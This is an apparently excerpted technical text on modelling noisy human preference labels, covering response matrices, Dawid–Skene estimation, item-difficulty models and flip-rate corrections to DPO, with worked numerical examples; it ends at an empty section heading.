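Suppose normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of £4 affects her comparison after she has weighed up the trains. She then picks the faster train 69% of the time in the first question and 84% in the second. Suppose instead that her value of an hour varies from question to question, also with a standard deviation of £4. She picks the faster train whenever that value is above £10, which is 69% of the time in both questions. A questioner can reduce the effect of the first kind of noise by offering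 trains that differ more, but this doesn't reduce the effect of the second.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated both kinds to study moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each of their 50 simulated people scored cases by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. They then measured how well the weights fitted to each person's answers predicted that person's answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

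To simulate response noise, they added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the difference between the two scores. To simulate preference noise, they drew new weights for each simulated person before every question, from a normal distribution around a fixed average. They compared two active methods with a baseline of random questioning. The Bayesian method picked the comparison with the most mutual information, and the other method picked the comparison closest to a tie under the current estimate of the weights.

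Under response noise, the Bayesian method predicted answers better than random questioning even when σ was high. At σ = 2, it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The near-tie method helped only when σ was small. At almost every level of preference noise, neither method did noticeably better than random questioning.

The train example suggests one reason for the contrast, since choosing pairs that differ more doesn't reduce preference noise. But the simulation also had unequal amounts of the two kinds of noise. The features ranged from 1 to 10, so for a typical random pair, noise in the weights changed the score difference about four times as much as response noise with the same σ. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than its source.

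Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose weights changed once, partway through. With 5 features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they were still using outdated answers to choose questions.

Real people seem to show both kinds of noise. Keswani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants judged 60 kidney comparisons a day for ten days. Many participants' estimated weights shifted considerably between days. On some repeated comparisons, participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time, and seemed to do so more often when they found the comparison difficult.

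### Mistakes that repeat

So far, we have assumed that each time a question is repeated, the answer carries a new error. Chen and Wong (2024), in *Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback*, call these errors random and distinguish them from persistent errors, which recur every time the question is asked. In their example, a shopper compares a $5,000 car with a slightly worse one reduced from $10,000 to $5,000. The discount sways her toward the worse car, and would do so again if she were asked later.

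Asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces a random error rate of 5% to 0.7%, but it doesn't reduce a persistent error rate. Chen and Wong found that the accuracy of an existing method that relies on repeated questions fell by more than 10% when the errors were persistent. Persistent errors also make people look more reliable than they are. If all of a person's errors persist, her repeated answers always agree, and an error rate estimated from their agreement is zero.

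Chen and Wong's own methods use questions about different pairs and keep an option until it conflicts with more than a set number of answers. In a study with 25 participants choosing holiday rentals, they counted 16 errors in 272 answers, or about 6%. The true rate may be higher, because they counted only the fewest errors that could explain each person's final choice. But the count may also include sensible choices that their simple weighted-sum model of preferences cannot represent.

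A second study looked for persistent errors caused by discounts. Participants chose among rentals after seeing the original price and the percentage off, and later after seeing only the final price. Of the 21 who ended up preferring the rental they had chosen by final price, 7 said that their earlier choice cost more than they had expected. The researchers took this as a sign of persistent error, but being surprised once doesn't show that someone would repeat the mistake.

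For 5 of the 21, the list that Chen and Wong's method had produced from the discount questions left out the best rental. The method assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but a bias toward discounts pushes every answer about a discounted rental in the same direction. Showing people the final price is probably a better remedy than asking more questions.

### Making people fit the model

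Changing the display can bring people's answers closer to the model used to interpret them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested several such changes with a simple delivery game. Participants learned how many points each event was worth and then compared pairs of short routes. One model assumes that people prefer the route with the higher partial return, which is the number of points it earns. Another assumes that they prefer the route with the lower regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best possible play. A route that picks up a coin but moves away from the goal can have both a higher partial return and a higher regret than the other route, so the two models can predict different preferences.

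| Change | People per group | Did answers fit the intended model better? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both models |
| Training people to use one measure | 10 | Yes, for both models |
| The same training, then a different game | 10 | Points only |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Points only, by a small margin |

The table counts only statistically significant improvements. The first change is impractical outside an experiment, because a developer who could calculate the points wouldn't need to ask anyone. Training can be used in practice, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not apply that skill to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the participants were tired, and the participants' own reports of their focus support this.

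A better fit didn't guarantee a better result. People trained on points gave answers that matched the points model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to worse play than those learned from the control group's answers. Rewording the question is the easiest change, but it can favour an unintended model. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to favour a third model significantly increased the fit to the regret model instead.

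These changes mostly affect which quantity people compare. They were not designed to change how errors depend on the gap between the options, which is where Bradley–Terry and a fixed matrix differ. The participants had also been taught what to value. Someone judging whether a reply is harmful brings her own values, and training her to apply a formula could replace her judgement with the designer's.

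### When a fixed matrix is good enough

The main argument for Bradley–Terry is that people seem to err more on close calls. The evidence includes the kidney study and small samples of people who compared chatbot replies twice and repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. Success in simulations is weaker support, because the simulated labels commonly come from the Bradley–Terry model itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) generated its labels this way because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. Such experiments can show that a method works if people follow the model, but not that people follow it.

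A fixed matrix is the better choice when most errors come from slips or from habits such as favouring the first option. It also doesn't require the researcher to decide how scores turn into probabilities.

A single matrix can be adequate even when errors depend on the gap, provided that the gaps are similar and the mix of easy and hard comparisons stays the same. If half the comparisons have an accuracy of 85% and half 95%, pooling them into a single row with 90% accuracy loses only 0.021 bits per answer, compared with 0.118 bits when the accuracies are 55% and 90%. If the share of slight preferences in the earlier example rises from 50% to 80%, the average accuracy falls from 72.5% to 62%, and a matrix estimated on the old mix gives too much weight to every answer.

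Adaptive questioning changes the mix by design, so under Bradley–Terry a question can lose most of its information even if its u stays the same. Suppose the traveller follows the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of £2, and values an hour at either £5 or £15 with equal probability. Asking whether she would pay £10 to save an hour gives a gap of £5 either way, and her answer provides 0.61 bits of information. After many more questions, the questioner may have narrowed her value of an hour to either £9.50 or £10.50. The same question again splits the probability evenly, but the gap is now 50p and the answer provides only 0.011 bits. A fixed matrix estimated from the early questions would still give 0.61 bits.

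To keep the simplicity of fixed matrices, a questioner could estimate two, one for pairs with a large expected gap and one for pairs with a small one, and switch to the second as the belief narrows.

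## How can the matrix be estimated when the underlying answer is never seen?

Estimating a response matrix is easy for a researcher who already knows the underlying answers. She can add test comparisons with an obvious winner to the questionnaire and count the responses. Suppose the first text is plainly better in 50 tests and the second in another 50. The person who leans towards the first text might answer like this:

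| Underlying answer | Recorded "first" | Recorded "second" | Estimated row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 5 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Second | 15 | 35 | (0.3, 0.7) |

With 50 tests per row, the standard error is about 0.04 for the upper row and 0.06 for the lower. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) treats matrices counted this way as the ideal, which methods without known answers can only approximate.

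Test comparisons with known answers may not represent the real ones. People probably make fewer mistakes on the tests, because comparisons with an obvious winner are easier. A matrix estimated from easy tests would greatly overstate an annotator's reliability on close comparisons. For many preference questions, such as which of two poems is more moving, the researcher has no known answers at all.

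### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question measures consistency, so it misses persistent errors. Suppose a person's underlying preference is for the second text in each of 100 comparisons. In 20 of them the first text is longer, and its length always leads her to favour it. She also presses the wrong button 5% of the time. If she answers everything twice, she agrees with herself 90.5% of the time, which suggests an error rate of 5%. Her actual error rate is 23%, because she is wrong in 95% of the comparisons where length misleads her.

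Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues discuss the same problem for language models that label business texts in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). They call reliability (getting the same results on repeated trials) a prerequisite for validity. They also warn that labels that are 95% accurate can still bias a study if the errors are related to what the study measures. If two chatbots are equally good but 5% of the labels wrongly favour the one with longer replies, that chatbot will appear to win 55% of the time.

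### The Dawid–Skene method

Other people's votes can partly replace the missing answers. The standard way to use them comes from A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene's 1979 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Dawid and Skene wanted to combine doctors' judgements about patients, according to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025).

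So far, Z has been one person's underlying answer. Dawid and Skene instead assume that all annotators share the same underlying answer to each comparison, and that each annotator has a separate matrix describing how their answers depart from it. A shared answer is a reasonable assumption for a diagnosis but less so for a matter of taste. An annotator who consistently prefers short replies in a group that prefers long ones will appear to make many mistakes. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, likewise caution that estimates of ability may be unfair to annotators with valid minority views.

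Write y_ij for annotator j's vote on comparison i, and P_j(z, y) for the entry in row z, column y of that annotator's matrix. Let u_z be the share of comparisons whose underlying answer is z, which serves as the predicted answer distribution before anyone votes. If the annotators' errors are independent, the probability of all the votes on comparison i is

Σ_z u_z Π_j P_j(z, y_ij)

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the comparisons, and the method looks for the shares and matrices that maximise it. Because the researcher knows neither the underlying answers nor the matrices, she starts with a guess. She then alternates between inferring the answers from the matrices and estimating the matrices by counting responses against the inferred answers. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation (EM).

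The expectation step applies Bayes' rule to each comparison:

g_i(z) = u_z Π_j P_j(z, y_ij) / Σ_z′ u_z′ Π_j P_j(z′, y_ij)

Here g_i(z) is the current probability that z is the underlying answer to comparison i.

The maximisation step recounts the matrices, using these probabilities as fractional counts:

P_j(z, y) = (sum of g_i(z) where j recorded y) / (sum of g_i(z) over all comparisons j judged)

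u_z = average of g_i(z) over all comparisons

The procedure usually starts by assuming that the majority is right in every comparison, then repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may settle on values that do not maximize it. For example, if every matrix starts with equal rows, the votes appear to contain no information, so every g_i(z) equals u_z and the updated matrices have equal rows again.

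Researchers who have a few known answers can use them in the estimation. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labels what people can see and hear in videos, set each annotator's starting matrix from their errors on items with trusted labels. It also held those labels fixed throughout, so EM had to infer only the others.

### One step, worked through

Suppose Mia and Noor both have the running example's matrix, with a lean towards whichever text comes first. Tom is right 80% of the time in both rows. Call the first-listed text A and the other B. In one comparison, Mia and Noor vote for A and Tom votes for B. Starting from even odds, the products are

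A: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.081

B: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.036

The posterior probability of A is 0.081/(0.081 + 0.036) = 0.69. A majority vote would record A with no sign of doubt. Mia and Noor's lean causes the doubt, since each of their votes for A only triples the odds on A, while Tom's vote for B multiplies the odds on B by four.

The maximisation step counts this comparison as 0.69 of a comparison whose underlying answer is A and 0.31 of one whose answer is B. Tom's vote therefore adds 0.69 to his errors in row A and 0.31 to his correct votes in row B. If his other comparisons add 40 correct votes and 10 errors to each row, his estimated accuracy is 40/50.69 = 78.9% in row A and 40.31/50.31 = 80.1% in row B.

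The table shows what the researcher should expect, on average, from 1,000 comparisons if A is the underlying answer in half of them. She sees only the first two columns.

| Votes by Mia, Noor, Tom | Comparisons | Of these, underlying answer is A |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 333 | 324 |
| A, A, B | 117 | 81 |
| A, B, A | 57 | 36 |
| B, A, A | 57 | 36 |
| A, B, B | 93 | 9 |
| B, A, B | 93 | 9 |
| B, B, A | 53 | 4 |
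| B, B, B | 197 | 1 |

If she takes the majority answer as correct, she counts 436 comparisons in row B. Tom voted for B in 383 of them and Mia in 343, so their estimated accuracies in that row are 88% and 79%. The true figures are 80% and 70%. This method overestimates every annotator's accuracy because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. After two rounds of EM, the estimates fall to 83% and 74%, and further rounds bring them closer to the true figures.

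### How many annotators are enough?

Two annotators are not enough to determine the matrices, even with unlimited data. Without Tom, the table reduces to 450 comparisons where Mia and Noor both chose A, 250 where both chose B, and 150 for each kind of disagreement. The true matrices fit these counts exactly, but so does a model in which Mia never errs, A is the underlying answer 60% of the time, and Noor's matrix has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.375, 0.625). The counts fit equally well if Mia and Noor swap roles in that model.

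Two annotators don't provide enough data to determine the model's unknowns. When they choose between two options, they can produce four patterns of votes. The frequencies of these patterns sum to one, so the data supply three free numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of comparisons where A is the underlying answer, and one number for each of the four rows in the two annotators' matrices. With a third annotator, there are seven free numbers and seven unknowns.

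| Annotators | Two options: free frequencies | Two options: unknowns | Three options: free frequencies | Three options: unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 26 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 80 | 26 |

The votes of two annotators cannot determine their matrices, however many options there are, because many pairs of matrices would explain the votes equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless applies Dawid–Skene to two language models that classify code comments. The researchers took starting values from 400 human labels and added a prior that favours correct answers. Their estimates of the two matrices must depend heavily on these choices.

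Besides having enough frequencies, the researcher needs the rows of each matrix to differ. If Tom clicks at random, his votes don't help, and the researcher effectively has only two annotators. With more than two options, a result by Joseph Kruskal implies that three annotators suffice if their matrices are all invertible and every underlying answer sometimes occurs. Annotators who never report a tie would fail this condition, because their matrices are singular.

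The other condition is that the annotators' errors are independent once the underlying answer is known. If Noor copies Mia's votes, the best-fitting explanation is that both are perfect and that Tom is wrong whenever he disagrees with them. Similarly, if all the annotators share a bias toward longer texts, the method will tend to treat length as part of the underlying answer.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, tested whether experts depart from a numerical score independently of one another. Ten materials scientists judged the same 200 pairs of crystals from diagrams of the crystals' electron energy levels. If two experts depart from the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other at the rate e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁), which is 32% when both rates are 20%. For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts,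 the actual disagreement was lower than this, because the experts tended to depart from the score on the same comparisons.

Hard comparisons can also produce low disagreement, so low disagreement doesn't prove that the experts share a criterion. If nobody errs on half the comparisons and everyone errs 40% of the time on the rest, the overall error rate is 20%, but two annotators disagree only 24% of the time. Okabe and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusion on the size of the gap after allowing for difficulty.

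Even when all the conditions hold, one ambiguity remains. Exchanging the names of the underlying answers and swapping the rows of every matrix to match gives the same likelihood. In the example, Tom could be right 80% or 20% of the time, provided that Mia and Noor's rows are swapped too. With three options there are six versions. Starting EM from the majority vote usually leads it to the version in which most people are right. Wullschleger and colleagues recommend this start, and argue that a swap would be likely only if more than half the labels were wrong, when the data would be uninformative anyway. However, mostly reversed labels can still be informative, and a handful of known answers would be enough to choose between the versions.

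### Models with scores

Models that assign scores to the options also have ambiguities. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices determine only the ratio of the score gap to the temperature. Suppose a traveller repeatedly decides whether to pay £10 to save an hour, and accepts 73% of the time. She may value an hour at £12 with a temperature of £2, or at £11 with a temperature of £1. Asking whether she would pay £14 would distinguish the two cases, because she would accept 27% of the time in the first and 5% in the second. Repeating the £10 question would not.

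In that example, money provides a fixed unit. When nothing does, the researcher has to choose one. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much weight a user gives to various qualities of a text. Weights of 2 and 1 with a temperature of 1 predict the same choices as weights of 2/3 and 1/3 with a temperature of 1/3. The paper requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which leaves only the second pair, so the data can determine both the weights and the temperature. It also rescales the differences between two texts so that the largest is always 1. This removes information about how far apart the texts are, so the model treats a subtle contrast and a stark one alike if the qualities differ in the same proportions.

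Estimating flip rates also requires an assumption. When a Bradley–Terry choice flips with probability ε, the probability of recording the first option is q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, as before. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p leaves q unchanged, so a 10% flip rate with the first option ahead gives the same q as a 90% flip rate with the second option ahead by the same amount. When ε is one half, q is 0.5 for every pair, and the answers contain no information about the scores. Researchers therefore assume that ε is below one half.

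Answers about a single pair are still not enough to distinguish flips from close scores. If people choose A over B 82% of the time, p could be 0.82 with no flips or 0.9 with 10% flips. Adding a third option, C, can help because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose A leads B by 2 points, B leads C by 2, and 5% of labels flip. People then record the weaker option 15.7% of the time in each comparison. If there were no flips, those rates would imply that people record C over A 3.4% of the time, but the actual rate is 6.6%. The excess reveals the flips if choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve, but other noise that increases mistakes on easy comparisons could produce a similar excess.

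Okabe and colleagues similarly estimated a flip rate by fitting a score to 3,504 expert labels while allowing for reversed ones. They estimated that about 5% of the labels were reversed. Since 21% of the votes disagreed with the numerical score, they concluded that mistakes could not explain most of the disagreement.

If experts may differ in how far they can be trusted, the direction of the whole scale becomes uncertain. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues give each expert k a trust value α_k and model the probability of preferring the first option as

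σ(α_k Δ)

A positive trust value means that the expert follows the scores, zero means random answers, and a negative value means reversed answers. Small positive trust works like a high temperature. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value doesn't change the predictions, so the votes alone can't show whether seven experts are reliable and three reversed or the other way round. A robot trained on the wrong version would learn to do the opposite of what people want.

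Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones. Their method starts with all scores at zero and equal weight for every expert, so the larger group sets the initial direction. As the scores grow, the method assigns negative trust to experts who disagree with them. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. It cannot correct the result when most experts answer in reverse.

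### Small samples

Frequencies estimated from a few answers can be too extreme. Suppose Tom has judged five comparisons where the answer was A, and answered all five correctly. His estimated row for A is then (1, 0), so if he later votes for B, that vote would rule out A, even if a hundred other people voted for A.

A Dirichlet prior prevents this by adding imaginary answers, called pseudo-counts, to each row. If a row has n real answers, n_y of which are y, and α_y pseudo-counts for each y, the estimate becomes

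(n_y + α_y) / (n + Σ α_y)

With two pseudo-counts for A and one for B, Tom's row is (7/8, 1/8), and a later vote for B only reduces the odds on A. The pseudo-counts matter less as real answers accumulate.

The need for a prior grows quickly with the number of options. In one dataset that Wullschleger and colleagues examined, 44 people sorted music clips into ten genres. A ten-by-ten response matrix has 90 free entries, but the average annotator provided only 67 labels. Their own models assume that everyone's ability comes from a common distribution, so the estimate for someone with few labels stays close to the group average.

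Pseudo-counts can also come from other annotators. Kay and colleagues estimate matrices for image and text classifiers rather than people. They begin with a weak prior of 50% accuracy and compare each classifier's predictions with the consensus. By default, agreeing with the consensus on five items counts as much as one known answer. They then pay a human expert to label selected items, and these known answers gradually replace the initial estimates.

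A strong prior can hide real errors. *VGGSounder* gave its in-house experts 50 pseudo-counts for correct answers so that the method would trust them from the start. If an expert got 40 of 50 real answers right, adding 50 imaginary correct ones would raise the estimate of their accuracy from 80% to 90%.

Small samples also distort row entropy. The entropy of the observed frequencies is too low on average, because chance makes a sample look more uneven than the probabilities behind it. In the extreme case of a single answer, the estimated entropy is always zero. For a row with m options and n answers, the shortfall is roughly

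(m − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

For a three-option row seen 20 times, the estimated entropy is too low by about 0.07 bits on average. A row of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), for example, has a true entropy of 0.92 bits, but the estimates would average about 0.85. George Miller, who reviewed the early experiments on telling tones apart, proposed adding the shortfall back to the estimate.

Underestimating row entropy makes people seem more informative than they are. If someone's three rows are identical, her answers reveal nothing. But with 20 observations per row, the estimated row entropies come out about 0.07 bits too low, while the entropy estimated from all 60 answers pooled is only about 0.02 bits too low. She therefore appears to reveal roughly 0.05 bits per question, and over 1,000 questions a researcher would wrongly credit her with nearly 50 bits of information.

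Pseudo-counts can instead raise the entropy estimate. If the row (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) yields 16, 2 and 2 answers, adding one to each count gives 17, 3 and 3, and the entropy rises to 1.09 bits. A prior that works well for inferring answers may therefore distort the noise estimate.

### When some comparisons are harder than others

Dawid–Skene gives an annotator the same matrix for every comparison, so the matrix can't be used to distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one who received the hard cases. If a comparison is so ambiguous that both answers have a weight of 0.5, any vote on it counts as half an error, and an annotator who received only such comparisons would have an estimated accuracy of 50%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* claims that the method does not unfairly penalise annotators who labelled many ambiguous comparisons, because it estimates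 the matrices and the true preferences together, but the equations don't support this claim.

GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. As Wullschleger and colleagues write it, annotator j is right about item i with probability

σ(θ_j e^(γ_i))

Here θ_j is the annotator's ability, and e^(γ_i) is larger for easier items. An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when e^(γ_i) is 1, 73% when it is 0.5, and 55% when it is 0.1. Someone with zero ability is right half the time on every item, and someone with negative ability is usually wrong. The researcher again alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the abilities and difficulties.

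GLAD has the same error curve as the Bradley–Terry model, with e^(γ_i) as the size of the score gap and θ_j as one divided by the annotator's temperature. But Bradley–Terry computes every gap from one score per item, whereas GLAD estimates each comparison's gap separately. GLAD can therefore handle cycles in people's choices but needs several votes on every comparison. Its scale is also ambiguous, since doubling every θ_j and halving every e^(γ_i) leaves the error probabilities unchanged.

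The basic version of GLAD gives an annotator the same accuracy whichever answer is correct, so it would capture Mia's average accuracy of 80% but not her lean towards A. It also assumes that difficulty can only bring a competent annotator down to chance. In the simplest model from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing tests, the probability of a right answer is σ(θ_j − β_i), where θ_j is the annotator's ability and β_i is the item's difficulty. An annotator with an ability of 2 is then right only 27% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 3. This suits misleading questions, such as one where a discount makes the worse car look like a bargain. If the question misleads most annotators, though, a method that starts from the majority vote will probably converge on the wrong answer and give the question a low difficulty.

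Wullschleger and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their extended models, the chance of a correct vote depends on the annotator's ability, the item's difficulty and an adjustment for each underlying answer. When the annotator errs, a separate table gives the probability of each wrong answer. These models account for both Mia's lean and the difference between hard and easy comparisons, but they have many more numbers to estimate.

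### Comparisons with majority vote

In simulations, Dawid–Skene often beats majority vote by a wide margin. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated 12 annotators labelling 1,500 items, each with two possible answers. Five annotators were experts with accuracies between 85% and 97%, five were mediocre (58% to 72%), and two were adversarial (35% to 50%). The table gives the percentage of correct labels recovered by majority vote and then by Dawid–Skene, averaged over 60 runs. In the last line, each annotator mislabels one kind of item more often than the other, much as Mia does.

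| Simulated annotators | 3 votes per item | 5 votes per item | 7 votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 81.2, 88.2 | 87.3, 94.4 | 91.0, 97.0 |
| Mediocre annotators replace adversarial ones | 85.4, 88.7 | 91.1, 94.6 | 94.2, 97.2 |
| Errors depend on the underlying answer | 79.4, 88.1 | 84.1, 95.0 | 86.8, 97.5 |

Dawid–Skene gains most in the last line because it estimates a separate error rate for each underlying answer. Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule, used in a real product-classification system, that raises an annotator's weight after each agreement with the consensus and lowers it after each disagreement. It barely improved on majority vote because the weights have an upper limit, which both the experts and the mediocre annotators usually reached, so their votes counted equally.

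These simulated annotators make independent errors, and every item is equally hard for them, as the Dawid–Skene model assumes. Wullschleger and colleagues used votes from real people on six datasets with expert-confirmed answers.

| Dataset | Task | Votes per item | Average annotator accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | Telling apart look-alike animals | 5.0 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
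| MusicGenres | Naming the genre of a clip | 4.2 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| RTE | Judging whether one text implies another | 10.0 | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| SentimentPolarity | Judging whether a film review is positive | 5.6 | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR10H | Classifying small images | 51.4 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR10N | Classifying small images | 3.0 | 82.1% | 91.2% |

With 51 votes per image, majority vote leaves almost no room for improvement. For music, majority vote does worse than the average annotator, perhaps because the average counts every annotator equally, while the few who did most of the labelling have more influence on the votes.

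Item response models recovered the labels best on four of the six datasets, but Wullschleger and colleagues describe the lead over the next-best method as small. Dawid–Skene did well on the look-alike animals, where people confuse particular pairs of species, a pattern that a full matrix can capture. When the researchers replaced some annotators' labels on that dataset with random ones, the models' advantage over majority vote grew. Dawid–Skene was generally better than the item response models when few annotators were random, and worse when many were.

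In the same study, Wullschleger and colleagues tested whether researchers can learn about annotators without known answers by fitting each item response model twice, once with the correct labels and once without. The two sets of ability estimates agreed closely on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which had only three votes per image. Estimates of item difficulty agreed less well. Annotator reliability thus seems easier to estimate than question difficulty, perhaps because an annotator usually answers many questions while a question often gets only a few votes.

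*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority vote outperformed Dawid–Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, and uses majority vote to combine the labels of eleven language models. Weighting votes gains little when the annotators are good, and a complicated model can fit chance patterns as if they were differences in skill. Dawid–Skene still won by 3.0 to 3.5 points in Beskorovainyi's simulation with no adversaries, but more than half of those annotators were mediocre. Neither method can correct mistakes that most of the language models share.

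All of these comparisons depend on items with a known correct answer, which preference data usually lacks. A researcher could instead hide some of the preference votes and check which method predicts them best. But a bias that all the annotators share would make the hidden votes easier to predict, so a method that treats the bias as the underlying answer could predict them best.

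## Can training be corrected for flipped preference labels?

A developer who has estimated a response matrix knows roughly how often the labels are wrong, but not which ones are wrong. Two standard corrections use this estimate to adjust the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, while leaving the labels unchanged.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a comparison depends on one number, Δ. This is the implicit reward of the reply recorded as chosen minus that of the other reply. In this notation, the DPO loss given earlier is

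L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ)

Here σ(Δ) is the probability the model gives the recorded choice, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1. Reversing the label changes the sign of Δ, so the loss for the reversed label is L(−Δ).

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability ε of flipping. For two replies A and B, the response matrix is then

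| Label before flipping | Recorded: A | Recorded: B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − ε | ε |
| B | ε | 1 − ε |

The corrections also assume that the label before flipping follows the Bradley–Terry model. They remove only the effect of the flips, not the noise in close comparisons.

Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, and 20% of the labels then flip. The dataset shows A as the winner in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. With enough labels, plain DPO learns the 74%, so Δ settles at 1.05 instead of 2.20, and the model still prefers A, but too weakly.

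### Forward correction

The forward correction passes the model's prediction through the matrix before scoring it. The probability of the recorded label is the same as in the earlier model of slips,

q = (1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)

and the loss is −log q. In the example, training brings q to 0.74, which happens when σ(Δ) is 0.9. The model therefore learns what people chose before the flips.

The forward loss also limits the effect of a single wrong label. Since q is never below ε, the loss is at most −log ε (1.609 when ε is 0.2), whereas the plain DPO loss has no upper limit.

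Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the same correction by another route. They work out how flips distort the best-fitting model, and substitute the result into the ordinary loss. With a = ε/(1 − ε), they get

−log [ (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1) ]

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives q, so this loss differs from the forward loss only by a constant, and training with either gives the same model. Wang and colleagues derive one version for DPO and one for reward models, and report that both outperform existing methods.

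They also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, which would be useful because developers rarely know the true rate. However, the proof assumes that every label favours the better reply before any are flipped. Suppose people choose reply A over reply B 70% of the time, 10% of labels flip and the developer assumes 20%. The corrected model then learns a 77% probability for A. With the same rates, if people choose A 90% of the time, the model's probability for A rises towards 100%. An overestimate therefore preserves the order of the replies but exaggerates how strongly people prefer one to the other.

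### Backward correction

The backward correction looks for a new loss that equals the clean loss on average. Write L_A and L_B for the ordinary losses when the label is A or B, and C_A and C_B for the corrected losses. If the label was A before flipping, the developer sees A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging over the flips should give L_A, and the same reasoning applies to B:

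(1 − ε) C_A + ε C_B = L_A

ε C_A + (1 − ε) C_B = L_B

The coefficients on the left form the flip matrix, so multiplying by its inverse solves the equations:

C_A = [ (1 − ε) L_A − ε L_B ] / (1 − 2ε)

C_B is the same with A and B exchanged. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call training with this loss robust DPO. For ε = 0.2, the recorded order has weight 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and the reversed order has weight −0.2/0.6 = −1/3.

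To check that the correction is unbiased, take a label that was A before flipping:

0.8 × (4/3 L_A − 1/3 L_B) + 0.2 × (4/3 L_B − 1/3 L_A) = L_A

The L_B terms cancel. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the corrected loss is −0.627 when the recorded label is A and 3.035 when it is B. The average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the ordinary loss on a clean label.

The same method works for any invertible matrix. For the person who leans towards the first text, the inverse calculated earlier gives weights of 1.167 and −0.167 for a record of "first", and 1.5 and −0.5 for a record of "second". Robust DPO uses the same pair of weights for both records because its matrix is symmetric.

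### The cost of a high flip rate

C_A and C_B can be far apart even though they average out correctly. Their difference is (L_B − L_A)/(1 − 2ε), and L_B − L_A equals the gap Δ in favour of A. The variance of the corrected loss is therefore

ε(1 − ε) Δ² / (1 − 2ε)²

As ε approaches one half, the numerator approaches Δ²/4 and the denominator approaches zero, so for any nonzero gap the variance grows without limit.

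| Flip rate | Weight on recorded order | Weight on reversed order | Variance, as a multiple of Δ² | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.333 | −0.333 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 6 | 25 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 | 100 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 | 2,500 |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2ε)², which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive from their bound on the error of the trained model. They point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without changing which model minimises the loss. But this shrinks the signal by the same factor as the noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

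No correction can recover all the information lost to flipped labels, because a label that flips 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits about the true preference. When the flip rate ε is 0.5, the matrix has no inverse.

### Conservative DPO

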